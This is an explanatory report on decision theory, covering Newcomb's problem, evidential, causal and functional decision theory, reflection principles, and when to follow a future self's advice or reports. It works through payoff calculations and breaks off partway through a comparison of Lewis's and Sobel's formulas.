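# Whether to follow testimony from your own future self when your choices can be predicted

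## What is the problem, and what do the main decision theories say before any message arrives?

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when they cannot be sure how each option will turn out. Most of it deals with ordinary uncertainty, such as about the weather or a competitor's prices, but a smaller part deals with choices that someone else has already predicted. The problem in this report belongs to that smaller part. Someone has forecast what you will do, and you also have testimony from the person you will be after you choose, or at least a good idea of what that person would tell you. The question is when that testimony should change what you do.

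Suppose you have two boxes in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Yesterday, someone who has predicted many such choices with 99% accuracy predicted yours. If the predictor expected you to take only the opaque box, they put $1,000,000 in it. Otherwise, they left it empty. Before you choose, a letter arrives. It is in your handwriting, is dated next Tuesday, and mentions things that only you know, along with one line about the boxes.

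A lot depends on what kind of message that line is. "The opaque box was empty" is a *state report*, a message about some fact other than your choice, such as what a box holds or how a coin landed. "I took both boxes" is an *act report*, which gives the option you chose. "Take both boxes" is *advice*, which recommends an option without saying what happened. These are easy to confuse because people who hear one often infer another. If you learn that the box was empty and you trust the predictor, you will guess that you took both, but that guess is only as reliable as the predictor. Advice is even weaker evidence of what you did, since a future self who took one box and found the million in it might still write "take both" out of annoyance at missing the extra $1,000.

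### Where the message comes from

If the letter really comes from next Tuesday, it could give you what Gallow, in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, calls foreknowledge, meaning knowledge of future events that is caused by those events. The source could be a time traveller, a crystal ball or a prophetic dream. The mechanism matters less than the direction of causation. Something happens at the table, your future self remembers it, and the memory produces the letter you are now holding.

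You might also know what a letter would contain without receiving one. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal discusses an old variation in which a friend can see into the open back of the opaque box. The friend may not speak to you, but you know they would advise taking both boxes, because whatever they see, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Your future self will know what the friend knows, so perhaps you can work out what they would write too.

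The predictor may instead have written the letter, by forecasting what you would say next Tuesday and imitating your handwriting. Such a letter may be as accurate as a genuine one, but nothing that happens at the table causes it, so on Gallow's definition it gives you no foreknowledge. If it rests on the same forecast that decided what went into the box, it only repeats that forecast and will be wrong in the same one case out of a hundred.

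A genuine letter also raises the question of whether the future is settled. Gallow assumes that facts about what will happen are as settled as facts about what has happened. On this *single timeline*, history happens once and nobody can change it, so if the letter is true, events must turn out as it describes. But the letter may be false, because your future self can misremember or lie. In *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024) discuss a case, due to the philosopher Nikk Effingham, in which somebody tries to make a future self's bad news misleading precisely because nobody can change the timeline.

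In a branching history, the person who wrote the letter lived through one version of the week and you are about to live through another. Gallow points out that it is then less clear in what sense you could have foreknowledge of *your* future. How informative the letter is depends on where the branches part. If they part when the letter arrives, the predictor had already filled or not filled the box, so you and the writer share that fact, and a state report about the box is as reliable as ever. An act report is much weaker evidence, because it gives you the choice of someone very like you who had no letter, and you can do otherwise without making anything false. The predictor also made one forecast for a person with two continuations, and a record of 99% with people who never split does not obviously carry over to that case. Most of the philosophical discussion avoids these complications by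 assuming a single timeline, which is the natural assumption whenever a letter really comes from your own future.

There is no standard literature on when to follow a future self's testimony, so the arguments have to come from related work on Newcomb's problem, foreknowledge, time travel and the choice of policies.

### Newcomb's problem

Without the letter, the case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Taking only the opaque box is *one-boxing* and taking both is *two-boxing*. The payoffs are:

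| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal sets out the conditions a situation must meet to count as Newcomb's problem, and several of them matter once letters are involved. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. You have ample time to think after the predictor has set up the boxes, but your thinking cannot affect what they hold. You care only about the money from this one round. Nothing you know while deliberating should change how likely you think the predictor is to be right, given either choice.

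A letter can easily break that last condition. Neal finds that it fails in a published story about a game show, where an oracle called Cassandra asks one contestant whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can deduce that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice no longer gives her evidence about the box, and she is in effect playing a different game, in which the contents are visible. A state report that you fully trust would have the same effect. Advice need not, because if you could have written it yourself beforehand, reading it leaves you exactly as uncertain about the box as you were.

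### Three ways of ranking the options

*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act that would be the best news to learn you had chosen. For an act A, let w stand for each way the world might be, D(w) for how much you want the world to be that way, and P(w | A) for the probability of w given that you choose A. The value of A is then

V(A) = Σ P(w | A) × D(w)

where the sum runs over every w. The calculation makes no distinction between things your act brings about and things it is merely a sign of.

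*Causal decision theory* (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose effects you expect to be best. Gallow gives a formula that can be written in the same style. Let D_A(w) be how much you want what A would bring about if the world is in fact w. Then

U(A) = Σ P(w) × D_A(w)

The probability here is P(w), which is not conditional on A. Your act matters only through what it would bring about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes the difference in terms of how probabilities depend on acts. For a causal decision theorist, the relevant dependence is causal rather than merely evidential.

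One of Gallow's examples shows how much the two formulas differ. Two boxes, Lefty and Righty, always hold the same amount. Each holds $100 if the predictor forecast that you would take Lefty, and $10 if the predictor forecast Righty. You are certain that the forecast is right. By the evidential formula, Lefty is worth $100 and Righty $10, so you should take Lefty and even be willing to pay up to $90 to do so. By the causal formula, the boxes are equally good, because they hold the same amount whichever one you take.

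Gallow sides with the causal verdict. On this account, you control what it will be reasonable for you to *believe* about the money, and you mistake this for control over the money. If you could see $100 in both boxes and watched a friend pay $90 for Lefty, your friend would seem to be wasting money. An evidential decision theorist can answer that, if the forecasts are certain, nobody who takes Righty goes home with $100. I doubt that either side can persuade the other with this example, but it isolates their disagreement.

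*Functional decision theory* (FDT) is a newer theory. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose that you should choose as if you were fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs it or predicts it. They compare this to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 when someone enters 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum, although neither affects the other. A good predictor has an accurate model of how you decide, so when you ask what would happen if you took both boxes, you should imagine your procedure producing that answer both in your own head and in the predictor's model. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares claims only that the decision procedure controls what lies ahead of each of its instances, and does not claim to control the past personally. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the chooser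 selects a whole policy, a rule fixed in advance that pairs each possible observation with an act, though this makes no difference for the boxes alone.

Followers of FDT and EDT both take one box, so the standard case for telling the theories apart is the smoking lesion. In this imaginary case, a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking, so smokers get cancer far more often even though smoking does not cause it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and avoiding a death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. On a simple evidential calculation, you should abstain because smoking would be evidence that you will get cancer. More elaborate versions of EDT avoid this conclusion on the grounds that once you notice your craving, the act itself adds no further evidence. On both CDT and FDT, you should smoke. FDT gives this result because the lesion contains no model of your reasoning and does not vary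 with what your decision procedure outputs.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer a test of whether that difference is real or merely convenient. If a causal decision theorist could bind themselves to one-boxing before the predictor makes any forecast, they would accept, because doing so raises the chance of a full box. If they could bind themselves never to smoke, they would refuse, because doing so has no effect on the lesion. So the two cases differ even by causal standards. A causal decision theorist can grant this and reply that the binding works only because it comes before the forecast, so it is too late once the box is on the table.

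FDT also has a difficulty that the other two do not. A follower must ask what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output, which is a bit like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that no satisfactory account of this reasoning exists yet, and that working out which things depend on a decision procedure in the relevant way may be the theory's largest open problem. The description of Newcomb's problem specifies these dependencies, but they may not be specified when a letter of uncertain origin arrives.

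### The case without a letter

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the evidential calculation is short:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box. Neal calculates that one-boxing has the higher evidential value whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

For the causal calculation, let p be your probability that the opaque box is full, which is the same whichever act you are considering. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. If you are fairly sure you are a two-boxer, p might be 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000 and one-boxing worth $10,000. If you are fairly sure you are a one-boxer, p might be 0.99, and the values are $991,000 and $990,000.

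The causal decision theorist agrees about who is likely to end up rich. Having decided to take both boxes, they too expect $11,000 on average, but they think that taking only one would have left them with $1,000 less.

The functional calculation again gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so it also recommends one-boxing, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares ask choosers to suppose that their own decision procedure outputs "one box", in which case the predictor very likely foresaw this and filled the box. Choosers then suppose that the procedure outputs "both", in which case the box is very likely empty.

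One-boxers like to ask two-boxers why, if they are so clever, they are not rich. David Lewis, one of the founders of CDT, answered that this game rewards people who choose irrationally. Bourne and Caddick Bourne think this exchange can't resolve the dispute, since the two-boxer can ask in return why the one-boxer is not $1,000 richer, and each question has force only by the standards of the person asking it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the complaint about rewarding irrationality because the predictor responds only to what you are going to do, not to how you decide, and anyone can get rich by predictably taking one box. That seems right as a description of the game, but one-boxers and two-boxers still disagree about whether it settles what to do once the box is already full or empty.

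### Why the dispute is still live

Neal argues that the two sides are stuck because they rarely ask how the predictor works. Neal thinks a near-perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts in detail. On the view of consciousness that Neal assumes, the simulation would also be conscious, and you could not tell whether you were the original person or the simulated copy whose choice decides what goes into the box. If the two possibilities are equally likely and the copy cares what happens to the original, one-boxing comes out ahead by $499,500 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $1,000), even on a causal calculation.

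Nobody can build such a machine today, but Neal also describes a predictor that someone with enough money and few scruples could set up now. They would sort people into groups using facts such as education or place of birth, then run deceptive trials to find out how often each group takes one box. The accuracy would be modest (many of Neal's examples use 70%), but high enough for EDT and CDT to conflict. Neal favours two-boxing here. Some common cause links your choice to what the box holds, perhaps your upbringing or a book that many people in your group have read, and for any particular common cause you could name, taking both boxes gets you more. Neal concludes that you should take both when you don't know which cause it is. Arif Ahmed, a defender of evidential reasoning, had already rejected a step of this kind. Your choice is a sign of what the box holds only until you learn the cause,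 so Ahmed sees nothing wrong with one-boxing before then, even if you know that you would take both once you learned it.

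## Does the future self's better knowledge give a reason to follow its advice?

By next Tuesday you will know what was in the opaque box. You should ordinarily take advice from someone who knows more than you and wants what you want, so it seems that you should take your future self's advice too. This would give two-boxers a new argument, because anyone who has seen into the box will think that taking both was better. Whether the argument works depends on what you defer to your future self about, and the case for deferring is strongest for beliefs.

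### Deferring to your future beliefs

In 1984, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that people should treat their later selves as experts. Let P₀(A) be how probable you think A is now, and P₁(A) how probable you will think it is later. The *reflection principle* is then

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

If you suppose that you will later be r confident in A, on that supposition you should be r confident in A now. If you don't know how confident you will be, your confidence now should be the average of the levels you might reach, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

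Suppose you think the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, and you will get to shake it tomorrow. A full box rustles 80% of the time and an empty one 20% of the time. If you hear a rustle, you will be 80% confident that the box is full, and if you don't, you will be 20% confident. Supposing that you will be 80% confident tomorrow is therefore the same as supposing that you will hear a rustle, and the probability of a full box given a rustle is already 80%. The two possible confidence levels average 50%, which is your confidence today.

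Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, proves that your current confidence in A, given that you will be r confident in A tomorrow, is r under two main conditions. You must be certain that whatever you learn will be true and that you will *conditionalise* on it, which means that your new confidence in A will equal your current confidence in A given what you learned. To see why these conditions are enough, list every body of evidence you might have by tomorrow, and pick out those that would leave you r confident in A. Your current confidence in A given any one of these is r. Your confidence in A given that one of them is true is an average of these values, so it is also r.

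The principle fails when your beliefs will change through something other than learning. In one of the cases Briggs collects, you know that you will take a drug that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. This is no reason to think now that you can fly. In another, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget it, remembering only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. You shouldn't lower your confidence that you are eating spaghetti to 10% now. Van Fraassen (1995) compared most of the critics' cases to that of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be himself when he heard the Sirens.

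Van Fraassen originally argued that anyone who breaks the principle will accept bets that together are certain to lose money. In the drug case, you would happily take $1 today for a ticket that pays $100 if you can fly. Tomorrow, under the drug, you would buy it back for $99, so you lose $98 whether or not you can fly. Briggs accepts that the bets lose money but thinks they reveal self-doubt rather than inconsistency, since you can consistently expect to be unreasonable tomorrow.

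Briggs also shows how to treat a future self who is only somewhat unreliable. Let D be the amount by which you expect a future confidence of r to overstate what the evidence supports. Then

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D

Suppose a magician will tell you how a fair coin landed. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing, but he is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he tells you. If he tells you that it landed heads, the probability that it did is 95%, because he is right whenever he knows and half the time when he guesses. D is therefore 0.05, and if you suppose that you will later be certain of heads, you should now be 95% confident of it. In the drug case, D is the whole difference between 99% and your present confidence, so learning what you will believe should not change your confidence. For a future self who has simply opened a box and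 looked inside, D is close to zero.

Better knowledge doesn't help if your future self wants different things. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to charity once he retires. He can opt in now but cannot opt out later. He wants to opt in, but he knows that once he has retired, he will want the money to go to his children. The older Fernando needn't know anything the younger one doesn't, but he has different priorities, and any extra knowledge he has does not settle whose priorities should count. Newcomb's problem avoids this difficulty by stipulating that you care only about the money, both now and next Tuesday.

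### Deferring to your future wishes

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, extends reflection from beliefs to desires. Inspired by Edith Piaf's song, Arntzenius suggests that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Let Des₀(X) be how desirable X is to you now, all things considered, let Des₁(X) be how desirable it will be later, and let E₀ stand for what you now expect on average. *Desire Reflection* is the requirement that

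Des₀(X) = E₀(Des₁(X))

This allows your tastes to change. You can prefer bananas today and know that you will prefer oranges tomorrow. But it rules out wanting a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning you will want an orange for that same lunch. Someone with those desires might pay 10 cents today to change their lunch order and another 10 cents tomorrow to change it back. Arntzenius grants that they could foresee this and refuse the first trade, but still finds the pattern worrying.

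The argument about the boxes needs only a weaker principle, *Weak Desire Reflection*, the requirement that learning new evidence should not by itself change your desires in a way you could have predicted. In support, Arntzenius imagines a friend who has your beliefs and values and then learns something relevant. The friend is allowed to advise you but not to tell you what they learned. Surely you should follow the advice. A future self who differs from you only in having learned more is in the friend's position, so you should follow their advice too.

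Arntzenius then applies this to a small version of Newcomb's problem. Mary can take only an opaque box, which holds $10 or nothing, or take both that box and one that holds $1. The predictor is 90% reliable. Mary follows EDT, so she values taking only the opaque box at 0.9 × $10 = $9 and taking both at 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2. She types her choice into a computer, and nobody will act on it for an hour. During that hour she sees what is in the boxes, but by then she is no longer sure what she typed.

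If the opaque box is empty, Mary now values taking it alone at $0 and taking both at $1. If it holds $10, the values are $10 and $11. Either way, she hopes that she typed "both". She knew beforehand that she would hope this, but she still preferred to take only the opaque box. So her desires have changed predictably, though all she has done is learn something.

Arntzenius says that Mary can ask how much she values an act she has already performed, odd as that may seem, because she still has beliefs and values to put into the usual formula. The example also works without forgetting, for instance if Mary shares a bank account with a woman called Rosie and is unsure what Rosie will choose.

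EDT leads to this result because its probabilities are conditional on the act. Cavalcanti (2009) points out in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem* that once you know the prediction, the money in the box no longer varies with your choice. Looking into the box therefore removes the correlation that made one-boxing attractive, whatever Mary finds there. Suppose she is nearly certain that she will take one box. She then expects to value taking both at about 0.9 × $11 + 0.1 × $1 = $10 after she has looked, although she values it at only $2 now. If she is nearly certain that she will take both, the mismatch is in one-boxing, which she values at $9 now and expects to value at about $1 later.

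According to causal decision theory (CDT), taking both boxes is worth $1 more than taking one, whatever probability p Mary gives to the opaque box being full. Looking inside changes p to 0 or 1, but by the reflection principle for beliefs, the average of the values p might take equals its current value. Because the $1 difference is the same for every p, looking never changes a causal decision theorist's mind about which option is better.

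Arntzenius extends this result to cases where the outcome depends partly on chance, but only for information about how the world is up to the moment you act. That includes advice from a future self who has only seen into the box, but not from one who writes about how the rest of the week went.

A blog post by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, *Desire Reflection* (2008), raises doubts about the whole argument. Schwarz describes a parallel case with no prediction. Mary can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With a ticket, she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without one, she has a 0.01% chance, due to an administrative error. Buying is worth $499 and not buying is worth 10 cents, so she should buy. Later, when she has forgotten whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope she didn't buy one, because she would then be $1 better off. Mary can be certain of this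 in advance, and it is still rational for her to buy a ticket.

Schwarz concludes that Arntzenius chose the wrong version of the principle. A version modelled directly on van Fraassen's formula would be that X is worth v to you *on the supposition that* you will later value it at v. Mary satisfies this version, because she will value not having a ticket at $1,000 only if she wins, and winning without a ticket is worth $1,000 to her. The further step to an average fails because an option's value is not in general the average of its values under each piece of news, weighted by how likely the news is.

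A causal decision theorist can reply that winning the lottery should not make Mary hope that she had no ticket, since without one she would almost certainly not have won. On this view, Schwarz's case shows only that when a piece of news depends on what you did, how good it would be is a poor measure of what to regret. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the box do not causally depend on what you did. But an evidential decision theorist will ask why causal dependence should be the kind that counts, which brings back the original disagreement.

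### The informed friend

The friend who can see into the box is older than Arntzenius's paper. The philosopher George Schlesinger argued for two-boxing in the 1970s by appeal to such a well-wisher. Schwarz, in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, a post from 2021 on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, finds this kind of argument persuasive, despite the doubts about Arntzenius's version. Schwarz distinguishes two principles that the argument might rest on:

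- *General Preference Reflection*: if you prefer A to B on every possible answer to some question, you should prefer A to B without knowing the answer.
- *Special Preference Reflection*: if you know that A is objectively better than B, meaning better in light of all the facts, you should prefer A to B.

The special principle is the general principle applied to a question about all the relevant facts at once. Both support two-boxing, because you would prefer to take both boxes whatever you knew about the opaque one, and no further facts would change that preference.

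Schwarz also offers a practical argument for the general principle. Suppose you register a choice between A and B, learn the answer to the question, and can then switch for a small fee. If you break the principle, your favourite plan is to choose A and stick with it. But you won't stick with it, because whatever you learn will make you prefer B. (An evidential decision theorist may even pay to avoid learning the answer.)

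Ahmed rejects both principles. He argues against the general one using Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Newcomb's problem has this structure, for example when 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers face the 99% accurate predictor.

| | Full box | Empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxers | 99 people win $1,000,000 | 1 person wins $0 | $990,000 |
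| Two-boxers | 1 person wins $1,001,000 | 99 people win $1,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxers do better than one-boxers among people with full boxes, and also among people with empty boxes. Overall, one-boxers do far better, because nearly all of them have full boxes. If "prefer" means "would be happier to learn", then you can prefer two-boxing given either answer about whether the box is full, and still prefer one-boxing overall, without any mistake. Schwarz agrees, but replies that the principle is about which option is more worth choosing, not which news is better, and thinks it remains plausible when read that way.

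Ahmed also has a case that does not rely on treating preference as a matter of news. Before a battle, you can spend your money on drink or on armour, which would greatly improve your chance of surviving. Obviously you should buy the armour. Now suppose that a time traveller tells you whether you will survive. The armour is a waste of money if you are going to die, and you don't need it if you are going to live. So you should buy the drink whichever answer you get, even though you should buy the armour if you get no answer. If that is right, a better-informed adviser can be certain to recommend something you should not do.

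Schwarz doesn't accept that you should buy the drink on either answer. If you learn that you will die, neither choice is stable. If you decide against the armour, you should think it quite likely that you will die from a blow it would have stopped, which is a strange thing to be content with. If you decide to buy it, you should expect to die wearing it, and you may wish that you had at least had the drink. If you learn that you will live, and you care only about survival and drink, either choice can be stable. You can buy the armour and reasonably think that it saved you. Schwarz expects intuitions here to divide as they do about Newcomb's problem, in which case neither side can use the example to persuade the other. That seems fair, and it means that the armour case can't refute the friend argument for anyone who didn't already reject it.

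Ahmed replies to the special principle by denying that anything is objectively right in the required sense. Someone who knows all the facts knows what you will do. For that person, the probability of an outcome given that you do something else may be undefined, so they may have no evidential value to assign to the option you don't take. This reply is consistent, but it conflicts with what people ordinarily think when they choose between sealed boxes, which is that one choice would in fact have been best, even if nobody could have known which.

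### What a better argument needs

In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells defend two-boxing but reject the usual argument for it. That argument rests on the principle that you should never choose an option if another would be better in every state of the world that you cannot affect, and they offer a counterexample to this principle.

You can press a white button or a black button, with either hand. Each button gives you the contents of the box of the same colour. One box holds $100 and the other holds nothing. Yesterday, a predictor who wants to frustrate you forecast which button you would press and put the $100 in the other box. You earn an extra $5 for using your right hand, but the predictor is 90% reliable about right-handed presses and only 50% reliable about left-handed ones. Wherever the $100 is, pressing a given button pays $5 more with your right hand than with your left.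 But people who use their right hand average $5 + 0.1 × $100 = $15, while those who use their left average $50. Spencer and Wells think you should use your left hand.

Spencer and Wells point to two differences between the button case and Newcomb's problem, which a one-boxer might say are the same. In the button case, everyone chooses in a room with the same amount of money, so the left-handers' success cannot be due to having more money in the room. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers nearly always choose in rooms that hold more than $1,000,000, and two-boxers in rooms that hold $1,000.

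The more important difference is in what you can know while you are choosing. Spencer and Wells hold that you must choose the option that would pay most if you can know which option that is, and would still know it on the supposition that you choose it. They call this having *stable access* to the best option. You have stable access in Newcomb's problem, since taking both boxes pays the most and deciding to take both gives you no reason to doubt this. But in the button case, if you settle on the white button with your right hand, you should expect the money to be in the black box, so you don't have stable access.

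This matters for advice you have only inferred, not received. In the button case, you can know in advance that every future self who has seen the boxes will agree that the right hand is better than the left. On Spencer and Wells's verdict, you should still use your left hand, so Special Preference Reflection, as Schwarz states it, is too strong for them. On their view, you need to know which option is best, not just that one is better than another, and you must still know this once you choose it.

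Another of their cases shows how you can lose such knowledge when you act on it. Four boxes stand in a row. The two in the middle are transparent and hold $9 each. The two on the ends are opaque, and one holds $10 while the other is empty. The $10 is on the far right if the predictor expected you to choose a box on the left, and on the far left if it expected you to choose one on the right. If you believe you are about to take the $9 on the left, you can work out that an informed friend would send you to the far right. But if you go there, you should conclude that the predictor foresaw it and that the $10 is on the far left. Spencer and Wells think you should take one of the $9 boxes. Advice from a friend who had actually looked would be different, because you would learn from it where the $10 is, and the money would still be there when you reached for it.

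The argument for two-boxing no longer needs the discredited principle. You have stable access to the fact that taking both boxes pays most, so you should take both. A one-boxer has to deny that an option's objective merit depends on what it would actually pay. Ahmed suggested an alternative to Spencer and Wells, on which merit depends on what you would expect the option to pay if you knew every fact that your choice gives no evidence about. In Newcomb's problem, this is what a friend would expect if they knew a great deal but had not seen inside the box, because your choice is evidence about what the box contains.

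Spencer and Wells find Ahmed's proposal hard to believe because of what it implies in other cases. Suppose you can take box A, box B or an envelope that holds $40, and a frustrating predictor has put $100 in A and nothing in B. On Ahmed's proposal, the objectively best choice is the envelope, although A holds more than twice as much. I think most people would say that someone who took the envelope had missed the best option, even if they had chosen sensibly. Ahmed's proposal is coherent, but a one-boxer who uses it has to give up this ordinary way of speaking.

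### Does the advice tell you anything about the box?

One-boxers have a more direct reply to the letter itself. If your future self would write "take both" whatever the opaque box held, then reading those words tells you nothing about what it holds. You can check this with a *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the message is if the box is full with how probable it is if the box is empty:

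L = P(message | full) / P(message | empty)

To update on the message, you multiply your odds that the box is full by L, the probability of the message if the box is full divided by its probability if the box is empty. If your future self is certain to write "take both" in either case, L is 1 and your odds stay the same.

EDT uses the odds of a full box given each act. With a 99% predictor, these are 99 to 1 if you take one box and 1 to 99 if you take both. Assume that whether your future self writes depends only on what was in the box, not on which option you took. A likelihood ratio of 1 then leaves both sets of odds unchanged. The evidential values stay at $990,000 and $11,000, so a follower of EDT still takes one box after reading the letter. A causal decision theorist also learns nothing from the letter and takes both boxes, as they would have without it.

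A follower of FDT has a further reason to ignore the letter's advice to take both boxes. You and the predictor can both foresee this letter. If you would follow its advice, the predictor will have expected you to take both boxes and left the opaque box empty.

This reply is correct about the evidence, but it does not refute the friend argument. Suppose a doctor knows from your test results which of two infections you have. The same tablet cures both, so the doctor would prescribe it in either case, and the prescription doesn't tell you which one you have. You should still take the tablet. Advice can be worth following even when it gives you no new information, because the adviser has already taken into account the facts you lack.

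A one-boxer can accept this about the doctor and point out that taking a tablet is not normally a sign of having the worse infection. If it were, the case would have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, and the one-boxer would treat it the same way. So the likelihood ratio shows that a follower of EDT can read the letter and ignore it without being inconsistent, but not that they are right to ignore it.

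The calculation changes if not every future self writes. Suppose that satisfied future selves, who found the million in the box, write "take both" 90% of the time, while disappointed ones do so only 10% of the time. L is then 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the letter is evidence that the box is full. The absence of a letter is evidence too. Satisfied selves stay silent 10% of the time and disappointed ones 90% of the time, which gives silence a ratio of 1/9. The evidential values come out as follows:

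| | L | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every future self writes, and a letter arrives | 1 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Mostly satisfied selves write, and a letter arrives | 9 | $998,879 | $84,333 |
| Mostly satisfied selves write, and no letter arrives | 1/9 | $916,667 | $2,121 |

With a ratio of 9, the letter makes a full box more likely whichever option you take. Taking both boxes becomes much better news than it was, but still not nearly as good as taking one. A follower of EDT would switch only if L reached about 98,900. By then the letter is close to a state report, and they switch because they can infer from who writes letters that the box is full. The recommendation plays no part, since a letter from the same people that read "nice weather on Tuesday" would have the same effect.

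### When you can foresee regret

Two-boxers can be sure that they won't later wish they had taken one box, but CDT doesn't avoid foreseeable regret in every case. Arntzenius discusses an example from the philosopher Andy Egan. Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths, which he would like to do unless he is one himself. Pressing it is worth 10 to him if he isn't a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing it is worth 0. He thinks there is only a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing has a causal value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. But he also thinks that only a psychopath would be likely to press the button. Once he is sure that he will press it, he puts the chance that he is one at 90%, and the value of pressing falls to 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89. If he instead becomes sure that he won't press it, he concludes that he is not a psychopath and wishes that he were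 going to press it, so he regrets either decision as soon as he makes it.

Arntzenius thinks this is a real defect in CDT, and proposes that Johnny gradually adjust his confidence that he will press the button, recalculating as he goes, until he has no reason to adjust it further. He reaches that point when he is about 10% confident that he will press it and about 9% confident that he is a psychopath, because both options then look equally good. Arntzenius admits that the resulting theory is odd, since it prescribes how confident Johnny should be about what he will do, not what he should do.

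Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, thinks no such remedy is needed, because you can rationally choose something you know you will regret. According to Joyce, rationality requires only that you choose the act with the best expected effects, judged from beliefs that take account of all your evidence about what your acts are likely to cause. Johnny's evidence includes how strongly he finds himself inclined to press the button, so he can't simply rely on the 1% he started with. If he has taken that inclination into account and still regrets what he does, the regret doesn't show that he chose badly. This looks right for Johnny, whose future self would complain about either choice, so he cannot use the complaint to decide between them.

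The same thing can happen when values change. Pettigrew describes a writer, Cheragh, who is wondering whether to write the novel she has had in mind for years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the novel would then fall short of them, so she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay as they are, and she will wish she had written it.

In *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes* (2010), Briggs treats cases like Johnny's as elections in which the voters are the people you might become. In Newcomb's problem, one voter has taken one box and the other has taken both. They agree that taking both boxes would have paid more, but the one-boxer expects to find $990,000 and the two-boxer expects $11,000. EDT ranks the options by these expected amounts, so its followers can also claim to be listening to their future selves, though on a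 different question.

In Johnny's case, the voters disagree even about what would have been better, since each favours the option the other took. Briggs sets two conditions, which seem modest, on how a decision rule should treat such votes and proves that no rule can meet both in every case, much as no voting system can have every feature we would like. The result holds even if we know how strongly each voter feels.

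Briggs recommends a slogan from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, "Choose for the person you expect to become once you have chosen." One objection is that by this standard you should take an addictive drug if, once addicted, you would be glad you took it. But Briggs is concerned with future selves who have learned something from your choice and still want what you want now, and addiction would change what you want.

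## What should you do when the future self reports how things turned out?

Suppose the letter from next Tuesday contains a fact but no recommendation: "The opaque box was empty." If you trust it completely, you know before choosing that taking the opaque box alone gets you $0 and taking both boxes gets you $1,000. Followers of EDT and CDT agree on these figures, so they take both boxes. A follower of FDT may hesitate, because the predictor could have foreseen how you would react to such a letter.

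A letter from the future can also describe events that come after your choice, and these cases are harder. David Lewis left them out of a 1981 defence of CDT, calling them "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems", as Spencer (2020) recounts in *No Crystal Balls*. What you should do depends largely on whether your choice affects the event that your future self describes.

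### A bet you know you will lose

Someone is about to flip a fair coin and offers you a bet on heads. The bet costs $50 and pays out $150, so you gain $100 on heads and lose $50 on tails. Before you decide, you learn from a reliable source in the future that the coin will land tails. In Gallow's version the source is an oracle, but it could equally be a letter from your future self. You obviously shouldn't bet, but on some versions of CDT you should.

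The trouble comes from how these versions work out what an act would bring about. According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, the earliest causal theories assumed that there is always a definite fact about which outcome each act would produce. Lewis and Brian Skyrms assumed less, namely that there is a definite *chance* of each outcome. A chance in this sense belongs to the coin and the way it is flipped, and doesn't depend on what anyone knows. The coin has a 50% chance of landing heads whether or not you bet, so a theory that uses only chances gives

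U(bet) = 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $50 = $25

Not betting is worth $0. The letter has made you certain of tails, but this calculation doesn't use that certainty. The bet is still worth $25 whatever your future self writes, so you should take it, even though you will lose $50.

Lewis may not have been committed to this result. *Letters from Long Ago* (Rabinowicz 2009) compares his formula with a rival one from the philosopher Howard Sobel. Sobel weights each outcome by its chance if you act, while Lewis weights it by how confident you are that it will happen, given the act and the facts about what depends on what. A hunch that a process with a 50% chance of success will go well can therefore raise the value of starting it on Lewis's formula but not on Sobel's. Lewis thought the two formulas were equivalent except when somebody has foreknowledge, as in this case.

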